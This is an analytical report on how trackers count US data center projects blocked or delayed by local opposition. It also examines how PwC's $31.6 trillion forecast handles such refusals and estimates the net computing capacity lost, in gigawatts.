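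The likelier reason is that Heatmap Pro changed how it values projects. Meyer described the October figures as newly published, larger than other estimates and drawn from a survey of public records and financial information. If the staff assigned values to projects they had earlier left blank, the first-quarter figure would have grown too. In that case, comparing $41.7 billion with $130 billion would not show that cancellations tripled between winter and summer.

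Johnson gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which cannot be right because the third quarter of 2026 alone came to $64 billion. The intended figure is almost certainly $271 billion. Gutierrez put the total at as much as $172 billion by mid-May. Adding the third quarter makes $236 billion, and the remaining $35 billion is plausible for the six weeks in between.

Some accounts of Relae's totals are imprecise in other ways. A press release from Carbon Direct (2026) gave a total of $170 billion for Gutierrez's 46 projects, which is close to the top of the range. Gutierrez's own summary attributes the "cancellation" of more than $170 billion to local opposition, although some of the 46 projects had only stalled.

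### Announced values are plans for several years

Meyer compared the $260 billion of cancellations with the more than $800 billion that the largest US technology companies expected to invest in 2026. Developers would have spread the cancelled investment over several years, so the loss is a smaller share of the industry's spending than the nearly one-third found by comparing it with a single year.

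Suppose developers would have spent the $260 billion evenly over five years. Even if every cancelled project would otherwise have gone ahead, the loss would be $52 billion a year, or 6.5% of $800 billion.

Announced values are also uneven. Developers have good reason to give a town a large figure when they ask for a zoning change or a tax agreement, and they lose little if they later build less. Oracle's $165 billion Project Jupiter is larger than any quarterly total Data Center Watch has published. Listing it as delayed in the spring of 2026 would have more than tripled the group's total. SemiAnalysis, which follows individual sites, has criticised datasets that rely on unverified announcements. It agrees that delays and cancellations are happening, but it has also found sites on schedule that others assumed were late.

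This problem affects the number of projects less, but a $100 million server hall in a small Oregon port counts the same as the Digital Gateway. Neither measure can be used in place of computing capacity.

### The same project can count more than once

Suppose a developer plans one $10 billion campus. In February, the county board postpones its hearing after protests, and a tracker records $10 billion delayed. In May, the developer withdraws, and the tracker records $10 billion blocked. In August, the developer files a similar plan for a site eight miles away, where neighbours persuade another board to wait, and the tracker records another $10 billion delayed. Adding up the three quarters gives three projects worth $30 billion, although there was only one campus and the developer is still trying to build it.

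Under Data Center Watch's published rules, the August filing would be a separate entry, but it is unclear whether the move from delayed to blocked in May would be counted again. Tract similarly withdrew a plan near Phoenix and returned with a new one, though the new plan had the mayor's backing. If opponents had stopped that plan too, one developer's search for a single site could have accounted for about $28 billion of blocked projects.

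Commentators who add quarterly totals together may count the same project twice. BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled* summarised a Guardian opinion piece by the film director Adam McKay and Philip Eubanks, who runs the Climate Emergency Fund. The summary gave figures of 120 projects and $200 billion for the first half of 2026. These are the two quarterly totals added together and rounded, so they are correct only if no project appears in both quarters. BriefTea also said the 120 projects were in 49 states, but 49 is the number of states in which Data Center Watch found opposition groups.

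Heatmap Pro's count is less likely to include the same project twice, because a project is normally cancelled only once. A developer that loses in two neighbouring counties could still appear twice. Data Center Watch's annual totals may contain fewer repeats than the sum of its quarterly totals, if its staff remove them when they compile the year, but they have not said publicly that they do.

### Opposition is often one cause among several

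Data Center Watch warned in its 2025 report that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape". Other causes it named included the availability of utilities, economic incentives and broader market conditions, and it advised readers to assess each project individually. Quarterly totals, however, include the full value of every listed project, no matter how much opposition contributed to its failure. The Natelli campus in North Carolina, whose failure has two possible causes, would therefore add its full value to the total.

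How a project ended gives some indication of the cause. Of the 16 that Relae recorded in the third quarter of 2026, local governments formally denied seven and ended four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five, according to McLaren. The cause is clearer for denials and bans than for withdrawals, because officials made a public decision and usually gave reasons. A developer that could not find a tenant or a power supply may prefer to blame the neighbours, and one that expects to lose a vote may prefer to cite the market, so developers' explanations can overstate or understate local opposition.

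Developers withdrew four of the six projects counted as blocked in Data Center Watch's 2025 report, and those four made up about nine-tenths of the $18 billion in blocked value. Opposition was strong in all four places, and in Chesterton, Indiana, the town council had begun to reconsider the project's size and location before the developer withdrew. But developers rarely publish all their reasons for withdrawing, so it is uncertain how much of the $18 billion was blocked because of opposition.

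Relae's method deals with this best in principle because it excludes projects that failed mainly for other reasons, but someone still has to judge from news reports and meeting records why a company changed its plans. Gutierrez described the 46 projects as a documented set, not a sample, and made no causal claims about data centers in general.

### More than half of which projects?

The 45 projects that Data Center Watch counted for spring 2026 were more than half of the new projects on its own list, so the list had fewer than 90 new projects. For the wider pipeline, Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* reported 2025 data from Heatmap Pro showing that at least 99 of 770 planned US data centers, or about 13%, were contested. That share has probably risen since, but there is no sign that opponents have stalled half of all proposed US data centers.

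Data Center Watch's high share of stalled projects may partly reflect how it finds them. Searching petitions, social media and local news for opposition turns up projects that residents are already fighting. A data center that a county approves after a quiet hearing generates far less material to find. If the group starts tracking a project when a dispute appears, its list will almost inevitably show a high rate of delay. The same rate would be alarming for the industry if tracking started when the developer announced the project. The group does not explain in its free material when it starts tracking.

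An earlier figure from the group has the same limitation. In the spring of 2025, it found that 20 of 30 protested projects (66%) had been blocked or delayed. Meyer's estimate that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met backlash in 2026 also excludes projects that nobody fought. A developer who already faces an organised campaign can use these rates to judge the odds of delay or cancellation, but they do not describe the odds for a new proposal.

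Even among contested projects, the share cancelled is much smaller when measured by investment than by number of projects. Heatmap Pro put the investment facing sustained or meaningful opposition at roughly $1 trillion. The $260 billion cancelled is about a quarter of that if the trillion includes cancelled projects, and about a fifth of the combined total if it does not. Meyer puts the share at half by number of projects. The largest projects may survive opposition more often, perhaps because their developers can afford better lawyers and larger concessions, or they may take longer to fail.

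### Projects that no tracker counts

Some errors make the totals too low. If 40% of projects disclose no investment, a tracker can count their cancellations but cannot add their value to the dollar total. The projects without a published value may well be smaller or less advanced than the others, so scaling Heatmap Pro's $260 billion up to more than $430 billion to account for them might not give an accurate total. Meyer notes that developers are least likely to have disclosed a value early on, when a proposal is most likely to fail.

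The counts also have no category for projects that shrink. The developer DC Blox withdrew a $500 million data center near Richmond, Virginia, and later proposed a building a third of the size on the same site. Data Center Watch kept the original listed as blocked at full value, although its rule on revived projects might have made it a delay. If the smaller building goes ahead, opposition will have reduced the project's floor space by two-thirds.

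The counts also leave out opposition that fails. The $16 billion project in Saline, Michigan, went ahead, so it would not appear in a list of cancellations. Gutierrez found that lower-income communities and those with more non-white residents were almost entirely absent from the record of successful opposition. The trackers therefore provide little evidence of how often residents object and lose, or of whether poorer places object less.

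Proposals that developers never file are the hardest to count. Data Center Watch reports that Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium in June 2026 after Google proposed a data center in neighbouring Hermantown, and that Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium two weeks later to write its rules before any project arrived. A developer that rules out such places before applying has no application to withdraw and no investment to announce. If enough counties adopt moratoriums, the number of blocked projects could fall even as the effect of opposition grows.

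## What the $31.6 trillion forecast measures

The total that PwC published in September covers data center buildings, their power and cooling systems, and the computing equipment inside them. It counts only capital expenditure, so it excludes electricity, staff and other running costs. It also appears to exclude the power plants and long-distance lines that utilities build to serve data centers. The total includes data centers of every kind, although PwC's press release described it as investment in AI infrastructure. In Africa, for example, PwC expects countries to spend mainly on basic digital infrastructure that they will need with or without AI.

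PwC adjusts its forecast for inflation, giving all figures in real US dollars at 2025 exchange rates. *Singapore’s next data centre chapter*, an article by PwC partners Wilkinson and Mason, also gives the forecast in "real 2025 prices". If the forecast is right, companies will therefore report larger sums than PwC does. With inflation of 2.5% a year, the $1.8 trillion that PwC expects for 2050 would appear in that year's accounts as about $3.3 trillion.

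Annual spending rises from roughly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2030, and then to the 2050 figure. Straight lines between those three points would give a total of about $34 trillion, so spending in the model must grow more slowly just after 2030 than it does later. The United States accounts for $15.1 trillion of the forecast total, Asia-Pacific for $8.2 trillion, Europe for $5.6 trillion, the Middle East for $1.1 trillion and Africa for $255 billion. PwC attributes the American lead to the country's chip industry, AI developers, hyperscalers and "facilitative state-level policy". It attributes Europe's small share partly to "planning friction" and cites Amsterdam's 2025 ban on new data centers.

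### Why most of the money goes on replacement equipment

A data center building can last for decades, but PwC assumes owners replace the equipment inside it every four to six years. The most expensive items are graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. One building may need three to five rounds of equipment over 20 years, and PwC estimates that each dollar of construction leads to about $12 of equipment spending.

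A single large campus shows how this adds up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that a site with 1 GW of server power typically costs $44 billion, with $30 billion spent on computing hardware and $14 billion on everything else, including land and construction. This example assumes that the owner replaces the hardware every five years, that hardware prices rise only with inflation, and that the building needs no major upgrade.

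| Year | What the owner buys | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Land, building, power and cooling | $14 billion | $14 billion |
| 0 | First set of computing hardware | $30 billion | $44 billion |
| 5 | Second set | $30 billion | $74 billion |
| 10 | Third set | $30 billion | $104 billion |
| 15 | Fourth set | $30 billion | $134 billion |

Two-thirds of the $134 billion is replacement hardware. The total would be $104 billion with three sets of hardware and $164 billion with five. Epoch AI's starting cost may be a little low. The chairman of Foxconn, which builds AI servers, has put the cost at up to $47 billion per gigawatt with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

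In this example, each dollar spent on the site and building leads to less than $9 of hardware, compared with PwC's $12. Part of the difference may come from PwC's assumption that GPUs make up a growing share of the equipment, which raises the cost of equipping each megawatt of capacity. PwC also assumes no sudden change in chip prices. It treats faster chips as a way to do more computing with the same power, so they do not reduce the spending it forecasts.

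Across the whole market, PwC expects equipment to rise from 70% of annual spending in 2026 to 93% in 2050. Applied to its annual totals, those shares imply that construction spending will fall from about $240 billion a year to about $126 billion, while equipment spending triples. The $240 billion figure is close to a separate PwC forecast from May of $252 billion in spending on data center buildings in 2027, reported by BizTechReports (2026). In Singapore, however, Wilkinson and Mason expect construction spending to rise from $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year and equipment spending to rise from $5 billion to $16.6 billion.

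If a council refuses the campus in the example and nobody builds a substitute, the industry spends $44 billion less at first and another $90 billion less over the following 15 years. A tracker that listed the project at its initial cost would leave out two-thirds of that reduction. If the developer instead builds the same campus in the next county and its computing capacity arrives a year late, the industry still spends the whole $134 billion.

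Even so, a delay can reduce a total that covers spending only through 2050. A campus that opens in 2035 gets its fourth set of hardware in 2050. If it opens in 2036 instead, the fourth set arrives in 2051 and the forecast total falls by $30 billion, even though the owner buys the same equipment a year later.

### How long the chips last

Small changes in the replacement period can therefore change the total by more than any local dispute could. In *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs Global Institute analysis, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) call the useful life of AI chips the most influential variable in such estimates. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW data center costs about $13 billion a year, including running costs and the cost of capital, if its computing equipment lasts three years, and about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

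Lee and Greenbaum found some evidence of a longer life for chips. Older Nvidia models such as the A100 and H100 still earned enough in rent to suggest that they stay useful for five or six years or more. Owners can move old chips to less demanding work when new ones arrive. But Lee and Greenbaum note that the high rents might only reflect a temporary shortage of computing power. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes such a shortage in early 2026, when rising memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators slowed or abandoned their plans.

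Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a note from the university's technology policy center, concluded instead that old chips will find buyers, but at prices too low to justify a lifespan of five or six years. Anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling and the expertise to run it, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies that want to sell. The note also argued that once newer chips are plentiful, using scarce electricity to run an H100 will make no economic sense.

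By that argument, local opposition could raise spending on replacement chips even as it reduces construction. If developers cannot get new sites, the power at their existing ones becomes more valuable, and they have more reason to fill those data centers with the newest chips. But opposition could also lower replacement spending, because customers who cannot get new capacity will keep renting old chips, as the 2026 shortage suggests.

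### How far the total moves under other assumptions

PwC's central scenario is $31.6 trillion, and its plausible range is about $22 trillion to $50 trillion, depending mainly on how quickly people and businesses adopt AI. PwC also modelled two political changes, one affecting chip trade and the other affecting where governments allow sensitive computing.

| Scenario | What PwC changes | Total through 2050 | Difference from central scenario |
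|---|---|---|---|
| Faster adoption | AI use everywhere grows at the rate seen in the United Arab Emirates, the current leader | Nearly $50 trillion | About 58% more |
| Central | – | $31.6 trillion | – |
| Domestic hosting | Governments and regulated industries keep critical computing at home | $29.5 trillion | 6.7% less |
| Disrupted chip trade | US and Chinese export controls tighten and stay tight | $25.5 trillion | 19% less |
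| Slower adoption | Operators cut GPU purchases first, then construction | About $22 trillion | About 30% less |

PwC considers the central scenario the most likely under current assumptions, but it does not assign a probability to any of the five. The gap between the fast and slow adoption scenarios is close to the annual output of the US economy, which Bloomberg put at roughly $30 trillion in *Data Center Spending to Reach $31.6 Trillion by 2050 on AI Boom*, an article carried by Deccan Chronicle.

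A range this wide would hide even a large effect from local opposition. If refusals permanently removed a tenth of all US spending, the world total would fall by about $1.5 trillion, or less than 5%. Nobody could tell from the final total in 2050 whether refusals or slightly weaker demand for AI had caused the reduction.

The chip trade scenario is the closest PwC comes to modelling a long delay. Annual spending falls to about half the central forecast by 2030, then recovers to 8% above it by 2050 as the market catches up. Cumulative spending by 2050 is still $6 trillion lower than in the central forecast.

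Lee and Greenbaum are less worried about delays. They list permitting, grid connections, skilled labour and equipment among the bottlenecks that lengthen the time between committing money and opening a data center. In their base case, these bottlenecks slow construction but don't greatly reduce the total amount built. In their stress case, if enough projects stall at once, investors may begin to doubt that AI revenue will arrive in time to justify the cost, and companies may then cut their plans. Lee and Greenbaum thought in May that conditions were closer to the base case, "though the buffer is not wide".

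The two analyses disagree less than they seem to, because Goldman's runs to 2031 and assumes ordinary delays in its base case, while PwC's chip scenario assumes a permanent trade war. Local opposition in 2026 looks more like Goldman's base case, since developers can still buy chips and apply to build elsewhere. A wave of statewide bans might be closer to PwC's scenario.

### Whether local opposition enters the model

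PwC commissioned the modelling from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. For the central scenario, the firm first estimated demand in each country from economic growth and the spread of digital services, using an S-shaped curve in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. From this it derived a worldwide figure for capacity in megawatts of IT load, the power that the computing equipment can draw. It then divided the capacity among countries according to their advantages and, for the years to 2030, the projects already planned there. Finally, it multiplied each country's capacity by the cost of construction and equipment.

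The model first sets the world total from demand, so blocking a project in one place does not reduce that total. At most, a country that became harder to build in would lose some of its share to others. The analysts who cite PwC as evidence that the buildout will survive local opposition are therefore relying on something close to an assumption of the model.

PwC names six of the 11 variables that country shares depend on: electricity prices, transmission and distribution losses, the presence of hyperscale cloud companies, semiconductor trade, exports of computing services, and cybersecurity. None of the six measures permitting or public opposition. One of the other five might, and the list of planned projects could reflect some delays that were already known. PwC says Europe's central scenario is "already supply-constrained", so slow planning there probably affects the numbers indirectly.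 But the published method doesn't estimate how many projects communities will refuse, and none of the five scenarios tests a rise in refusals.

PwC warns in its text that policy and community consent can end up "blocking projects that the market would otherwise expect to be completed". In separate work on the data center economy, it describes a "license to build" that depends on zoning, water, emissions and community acceptance as well as permits. Data Center Frontier's *PwC Maps $31.6 Trillion AI Data Center Buildout Through 2050* concluded from the forecast that political permission is one of the industry's limiting resources, along with power and chips. That conclusion fairly reflects PwC's opinion, but it is not a result of the model.

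PwC gives power much more weight. It calls power "the binding constraint" in every region and says that whether the forecast comes true depends on how quickly and reliably electricity reaches data centers. But in the calculation, power seems to affect mainly which countries data centers are built in. PwC describes no separate limit on how much power the world's grids can supply. The $31.6 trillion is better understood as what the industry would spend if there were enough power, sites and chips to meet the demand PwC expects.

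### Other forecasts and how quickly they change

McKinsey's *The cost of compute* (April 2025), the best-known alternative forecast, estimated that data centers worldwide would need $6.7 trillion of investment by 2030, with $5.2 trillion for AI and $1.5 trillion for other computing. The AI estimate ranged from $3.7 trillion with constrained demand to $7.9 trillion with accelerating demand. PwC's forecast implies roughly $4.8 trillion for all data centers from 2026 to 2030, so McKinsey's total looks about 40% higher.

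Much of that gap comes from what each firm counts. McKinsey's forecast starts a year earlier and includes power generation and transmission. It assigns $1.5 trillion to energy, cooling, electrical equipment and network connections, some of which PwC includes in its figure for buildings. Without the $1.5 trillion, McKinsey's total would be $5.2 trillion, fairly close to PwC's. McKinsey mentioned regulatory hurdles as a possible cause of delay but, like PwC, did not estimate the effect of local opposition.

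Goldman's baseline is larger, at $7.6 trillion for AI alone between 2026 and 2031. Lee and Greenbaum calculated this from Wall Street's expectations for Nvidia's sales, adding the cost of the buildings and power that the chips would need. They do not present the result as a forecast, and they warn that estimates of the buildout are "far more conditional than they appear". For example, a higher cost per megawatt can raise the total even if nobody needs more computing. Traditional cloud data centers cost about $10 million per megawatt, excluding computing equipment, but those designed for the next generation of AI chips increasingly cost $15 million to $20 million.

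Forecasters have also revised their numbers quickly. In August 2025, *Data Center Capex to Grow at 21 Percent CAGR Through 2029* (2025), from the market research firm Dell'Oro Group, put worldwide spending at $1.2 trillion a year by 2029. A later Dell'Oro forecast, reported by Business Journal Daily, gave $1.7 trillion for 2030. By August 2026, the firm's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* (2026) had nearly doubled its January estimate for 2030. Dell'Oro cited higher spending plans at the hyperscalers, larger projections of power capacity and higher commodity costs. Its new figure for 2030 is almost three times PwC's, although the two firms published within weeks of each other.

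Similar figures can also measure different things. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* gives "up to $3 trillion by 2030" as well, but that covers several years of investment in about 100 GW of new capacity. Dell'Oro expects the industry to spend more than $3 trillion in 2030 alone.

Specialists nearly doubled an estimate for four years ahead in about seven months, so the exact size of a forecast for 2050 deserves little weight. The direction is more reliable, because equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. But all the revisions so far came during a boom, so they don't show how forecasters would respond to two years of disappointing AI revenue.

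### Why "on track" and 0.2% are both misleading

Tom's Hardware's *AI data center investment projected to hit $32 trillion by 2050* accurately described PwC's forecast as a projection when it was published. Uko's later phrase "on track" implies a schedule for measuring progress. PwC has published intermediate figures, but no yearly test that would show whether the forecast was failing.

Actual spending appears to be above PwC's path. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. PwC does not expect global spending to reach $1.5 trillion a year until well after 2030. The figures are not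 fully comparable, because company totals include some spending outside data centers and are not adjusted for inflation, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Strong spending now is weak evidence that the total will reach $31.6 trillion. About 85% of that amount would be spent after 2030, and most of it depends on replacement purchases that companies have not yet had to decide on. A spending boom in 2027 could even lower the total if companies overbuild and then wait longer to replace their chips.

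Official statistics can be used to test only a small part of the forecast. Spending on construction of US data center buildings reached an annual pace of $85 billion, up 73% in a year (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*). That Census Bureau figure leaves out servers, which make up most of the spending PwC expects.

The $68 billion in Uko's headline covers three months, while the $31.6 trillion covers 25 years. Dividing one by the other gives 0.2%, which makes local opposition look trivial because the periods don match. PwC's total averages $316 billion a quarter, and $68 billion is 22% of that. The stalled projects are all in the United States, where PwC's forecast averages $151 billion a quarter, so the share of US investment is 45%. With PwC's spending level for 2026 and the same US share, it would be about 71%.

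Those larger percentages are no more reliable as measures of the cost of opposition. The $68 billion that TechSpot reported is a sum of announced values, and developers may still spend much of it. The denominator, from PwC, is projected spending in particular years and includes new chips for data centers that opened long ago. Comparing megawatts would avoid most of these problems, because a megawatt of capacity is counted once, however often the owner replaces the chips.

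## How much computing capacity the stalled projects take away

In 2025, US developers cancelled 25 data center projects after local opposition. Those projects would have needed at least 4.7 GW of power, according to Heatmap Pro data reported by Gizmodo. Heatmap Pro counted at least another 3.5 GW in the first three months of 2026, about three times the previous year's pace. The 2025 projects were of moderate size, averaging at least 188 MW each. Lichtenberg reported more than 20 cancellations in early 2026, which implies a similar average.

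### Cancelled capacity and capacity under construction

Developers are adding several times as much capacity as they cancel. The research firm 451 Research forecast that US data centers would draw 82.3 GW from utilities in 2026, about 18 GW (28%) more than in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026). The forecast dates from December 2025, includes cryptocurrency mining and leaves out power that data centers generate on site, so it is only a rough guide to AI capacity.

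Sightline Climate expected less, about 12 GW for the year, and thought only 5 GW of that was under construction. Its estimate led to headlines in the spring that half of the year's new capacity faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rejected this claim in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. Using satellite images, they found more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone. SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, but satellite images of building sites are better evidence than a list of announcements.

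The property firms' counts also point to very rapid growth. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) reported that JLL counted 66 GW under construction in North America in mid-2026, with tenants or owners already committed to 95% of it. JLL had counted just over 35 GW at the end of 2025 (GlobeSt, 2026). The total rose by about 31 GW in six months, even though data centers that opened during that time were no longer counted. JLL's Andy Cvengros nevertheless called community acceptance "the defining challenge for this next phase of growth".

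CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) gives a much smaller figure, about 7.5 GW, because it covers only eight established markets. JLL finds that 77% of construction is in newer markets such as West Texas and Ohio, which leaves about 15 GW in the older ones. Some of that is in buildings that hyperscalers will own, and CBRE appears to count mainly space for lease, so the two figures are compatible.

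The 3.5 GW that developers cancelled in early 2026 equals about 5% of the 66 GW. But very little of it had reached construction, so other proposals are a fairer comparison. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, counted 241 GW of disclosed US projects at the end of 2025, a third of them under active development. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) found that announced projects grew by 101 GW between December and July, or roughly 40 GW a quarter. By that measure, new announcements were adding capacity more than ten times as fast as opposition was removing it. However, many of the announced projects will never be built, whether or not they face local opposition.

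### Why announced dollars convert badly into gigawatts

Heatmap Pro valued the first-quarter cancellations at $41.7 billion. Dividing that by 3.5 GW gives about $12 billion per GW, far less than it costs to build an AI data center and fill it with chips. The table compares this figure with two announced projects and several cost estimates. The estimates in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) come from Bernstein, an investment research firm, and the chip maker Nvidia.

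| Project or estimate | What it covers | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudburst campus, San Marcos, Texas | Announced value | At least $8 billion |
| Heatmap Pro's cancellations, January to March 2026 | Announced values | $12 billion |
| Epoch AI | Land, building, power and cooling | $14 billion |
| Bernstein | Everything, including chips | $35 billion |
| Epoch AI | Everything, including chips | $44 billion |
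| Nvidia | Everything, including chips | $50–60 billion |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Announced value | $94 billion |

The most likely explanation for the low figure is that most announced values leave out the chips. A developer that plans to lease a data center to a tenant pays for the land, the building and the power equipment, and the tenant buys the computers. The developer may not know which chips the tenant will choose.

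The figure may also be low because about 40% of projects disclose no planned investment, so Heatmap Pro's totals may include their megawatts but not their dollars. If such projects made up 40% of the cancelled capacity, the $41.7 billion would cover only the other 2.1 GW, at about $20 billion per GW. That is still well below the full cost, but at the top of the range Lee and Greenbaum gave for the newest AI data centers, excluding computing equipment.

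Some of the remaining gap comes from how analysts measure power. Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion is the cost per gigawatt that the servers can draw. Cooling and other systems also need power, so the cost per gigawatt for the whole facility is closer to $30 billion.

Project Jupiter in New Mexico, by contrast, has a high announced value for its expected capacity. The announced value is $165 billion, and in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI expects the finished campus to have about 1.75 GW of server power. That is about $94 billion per GW, far above any estimate of the cost of a single set of chips. The announced value may include later replacements, or more capacity than Epoch AI expects. A billion dollars of announced investment in Project Jupiter therefore represents less than a tenth as much capacity as a billion dollars in San Marcos.

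The more recent totals therefore convert to a wide range of capacities. The $260 billion that Heatmap Pro counted from January to September 2026 would be about 22 GW at $12 billion per GW, but 6 GW at Epoch AI's full cost. At the same two rates, the $68 billion of blocked and delayed projects that TechSpot reported for the spring would be between 1.5 and 5.7 GW.

The 22 GW estimate looks too high. It equals about 115 projects of the average size that developers cancelled in 2025, while Johnson reported that Relae's narrower count had only 16 stopped projects in the third quarter. A few very large cancellations could explain some of the gap. But Heatmap Pro has probably begun to assign fuller values to projects. If so, $12 billion per GW is too low for its newer figures, and the true capacity is smaller.

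### Who was behind the cancelled projects

Speculative developers seem to account for most cancellations. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that developers typically cancel before they have permits, a committed tenant, a grid connection or equipment on order. They consider a project past its riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits. Most of the projects that lost rezoning votes in 2026 had not reached that stage. Projects that already had land and power when councils refused to rezone are the more serious losses.

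Announcing a data center costs little, and many proposed projects may never be built. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large power users, mostly data centers, compared with the state's record demand of about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis judged 311 GW of the data center requests, around seven-eighths of their total, to be "phantom" demand. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, told Heatmap that he expected about 10% of current projects to be completed.

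The developers named in the best-known cases fit this description. Natelli and Tract are development firms, and Cloverleaf prepares land with a power supply for others to use. But hyperscalers, including Amazon and Google, also face opposition. A hyperscaler may be the intended tenant of a project under a developer's name, and nondisclosure agreements can hide this from the public.

The industry also needs newcomers. BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, with a combined capacity of 87 GW. It expects Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon to have 57 GW of US capacity in 2035, and everyone else to have 138 GW. Some inexperienced developers do deliver, such as DataOne, which had no track record in the United States when it began a campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius. It had promised the first 50 megawatts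 in four months and took 10 or 11, which SemiAnalysis still considered very fast. If local refusals remove many first-time developers, some of the lost capacity will be capacity that would otherwise have been built.

SemiAnalysis also argued that cancellations had barely affected its own forecasts. Over the six months to June 2026, its estimate of the capacity that hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of the year moved by about 1%, and its estimate for leased data centers moved by less than 5%. This is good evidence that opposition did little to reduce capacity in 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2029. Developers can take more than four years to go from buying land to opening a data center. SemiAnalysis expects early-stage projects to open in 2028 or later, so a county that refused one in 2026 could not have changed the forecast for the end of that year.

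### An estimate of the net loss

The net loss from cancelled projects depends on three quantities:

Net loss = announced capacity × chance that the developer would have built it anyway × share that nobody replaces elsewhere

Suppose developers cancel 10 GW of data center projects after local opposition. If 30% of that capacity would otherwise have opened, the opposition has removed 3 GW. If developers then build half of the 3 GW at other sites, the net loss is 1.5 GW.

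The table applies the formula to the cancellations that Heatmap Pro counted in the first nine months of 2026. All the inputs are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced capacity cancelled | 6 GW | 12 GW | 22 GW |
| Chance of being built anyway | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Share not replaced elsewhere | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Net loss | 0.1 GW | 1.8 GW | 10.6 GW |
| Net loss compared with the 66 GW under construction | 0.2% | 3% | 16% |

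The lowest and highest capacities come from the two ways of converting $260 billion into gigawatts. The middle one is a round number that allows for the doubts about 22 GW. The 10% chance is Freed's estimate, and 30% is close to the share of projects that Wood Mackenzie found under active development. The 60% allows for the possibility that developers who reach a public hearing are more serious than those who only file a request for power. The replacement shares have the least evidence, because no public dataset tracks developers from a refused site to their next one.

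451 Research expects US data centers to need about 167 GW by 2030, which implies growth of roughly 21 GW a year from 2026. At that rate, the low estimate of lost capacity equals about two days of growth, the middle estimate a month, and the high estimate six months. BloombergNEF's forecast for 2030 is 118 GW. The 49 GW gap between the two forecasts is much larger than even the high estimate, though the firms do not count exactly the same things.

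The high estimate is also unlikely because it combines a high chance that a project would have been completed with a low chance that it will be replaced elsewhere, and few projects have both. A well-funded developer with a tenant would probably have finished its project, but it is also the most able to build elsewhere. A speculative developer probably would not have built on a refused site anyway, even if it never replaces it. The true loss is therefore probably nearer the middle estimate than the high one.

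The pace of cancellations matters more than the total so far. Half of the $260 billion total came in the third quarter. If developers kept cancelling projects at that rate for a full year, the middle estimate would rise to 3.6 GW a year, or two months of growth. The high estimate would rise to 21 GW a year, as much as 451 Research expects the whole country to add. Developers would probably also find it harder to replace cancelled projects as more counties refused them.

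The formula covers only cancelled projects. It leaves out proposals that developers never filed because they expected to fail, and counting those would raise the estimated loss. It also leaves out projects that open late.

### What happens to contested projects that survive

Heatmap News estimated that developers cancelled about half of contested projects in 2026, up from about 40% in Heatmap Pro's review of 2025. Some of the others are still waiting for a decision. The rest go ahead, often after a design change, a second application or a lawsuit.

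The $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, went ahead despite a local vote against it, and one project of this size can offset the loss of many smaller ones. The $16 billion would pay for about 0.4 GW at Epoch AI's full cost. If the value leaves out the chips, as most others seem to, it would pay for about 1.3 GW at $12 billion per GW. That would be more than a third of the capacity that Heatmap Pro counted as cancelled in the first quarter.

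Whether a project is approved can also depend on which government decides. The San Marcos city council twice rejected a $1.5 billion campus, but in April 2026 the local county approved the Cloudburst project, which is worth more than $10 billion and has a planned capacity of 1.2 GW. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, developers increasingly look for land outside city limits, where they need fewer approvals.

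TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reported in August that AI companies were suing over local restrictions and had already had some success, including in Hill County, Texas, which gave up its one-year rural ban. Texas counties have few zoning powers, so this ban may have been easier to challenge than a city's rezoning decision. A small county may also give in before a judge rules because it has far less money for legal costs than the company suing it. Lifting a ban adds no computing capacity by itself, because it does not give the developer power, permits or a tenant.

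Opposition has delayed Project Jupiter, a well-funded project, but has not stopped it. The campus, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is meant to supply OpenAI. Oracle and its partners planned to power it with two sets of on-site gas turbines. The state's environment department received about 7,155 public comments on the permits, ordered a hearing and moved its decision from April to July 2026. On 27 April, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use fuel cells instead, which would emit much less nitrogen oxide. The fuel cells still needed gas from a pipeline that had not been approved.

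On 10 June, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis now expects no power there until 2029. Epoch AI still projected in November that the whole campus would be complete in 2028. Knuhtsen and colleagues blame the delay on opponents, who "slowed every step along the way", but also on permit limits and the need for a new pipeline.

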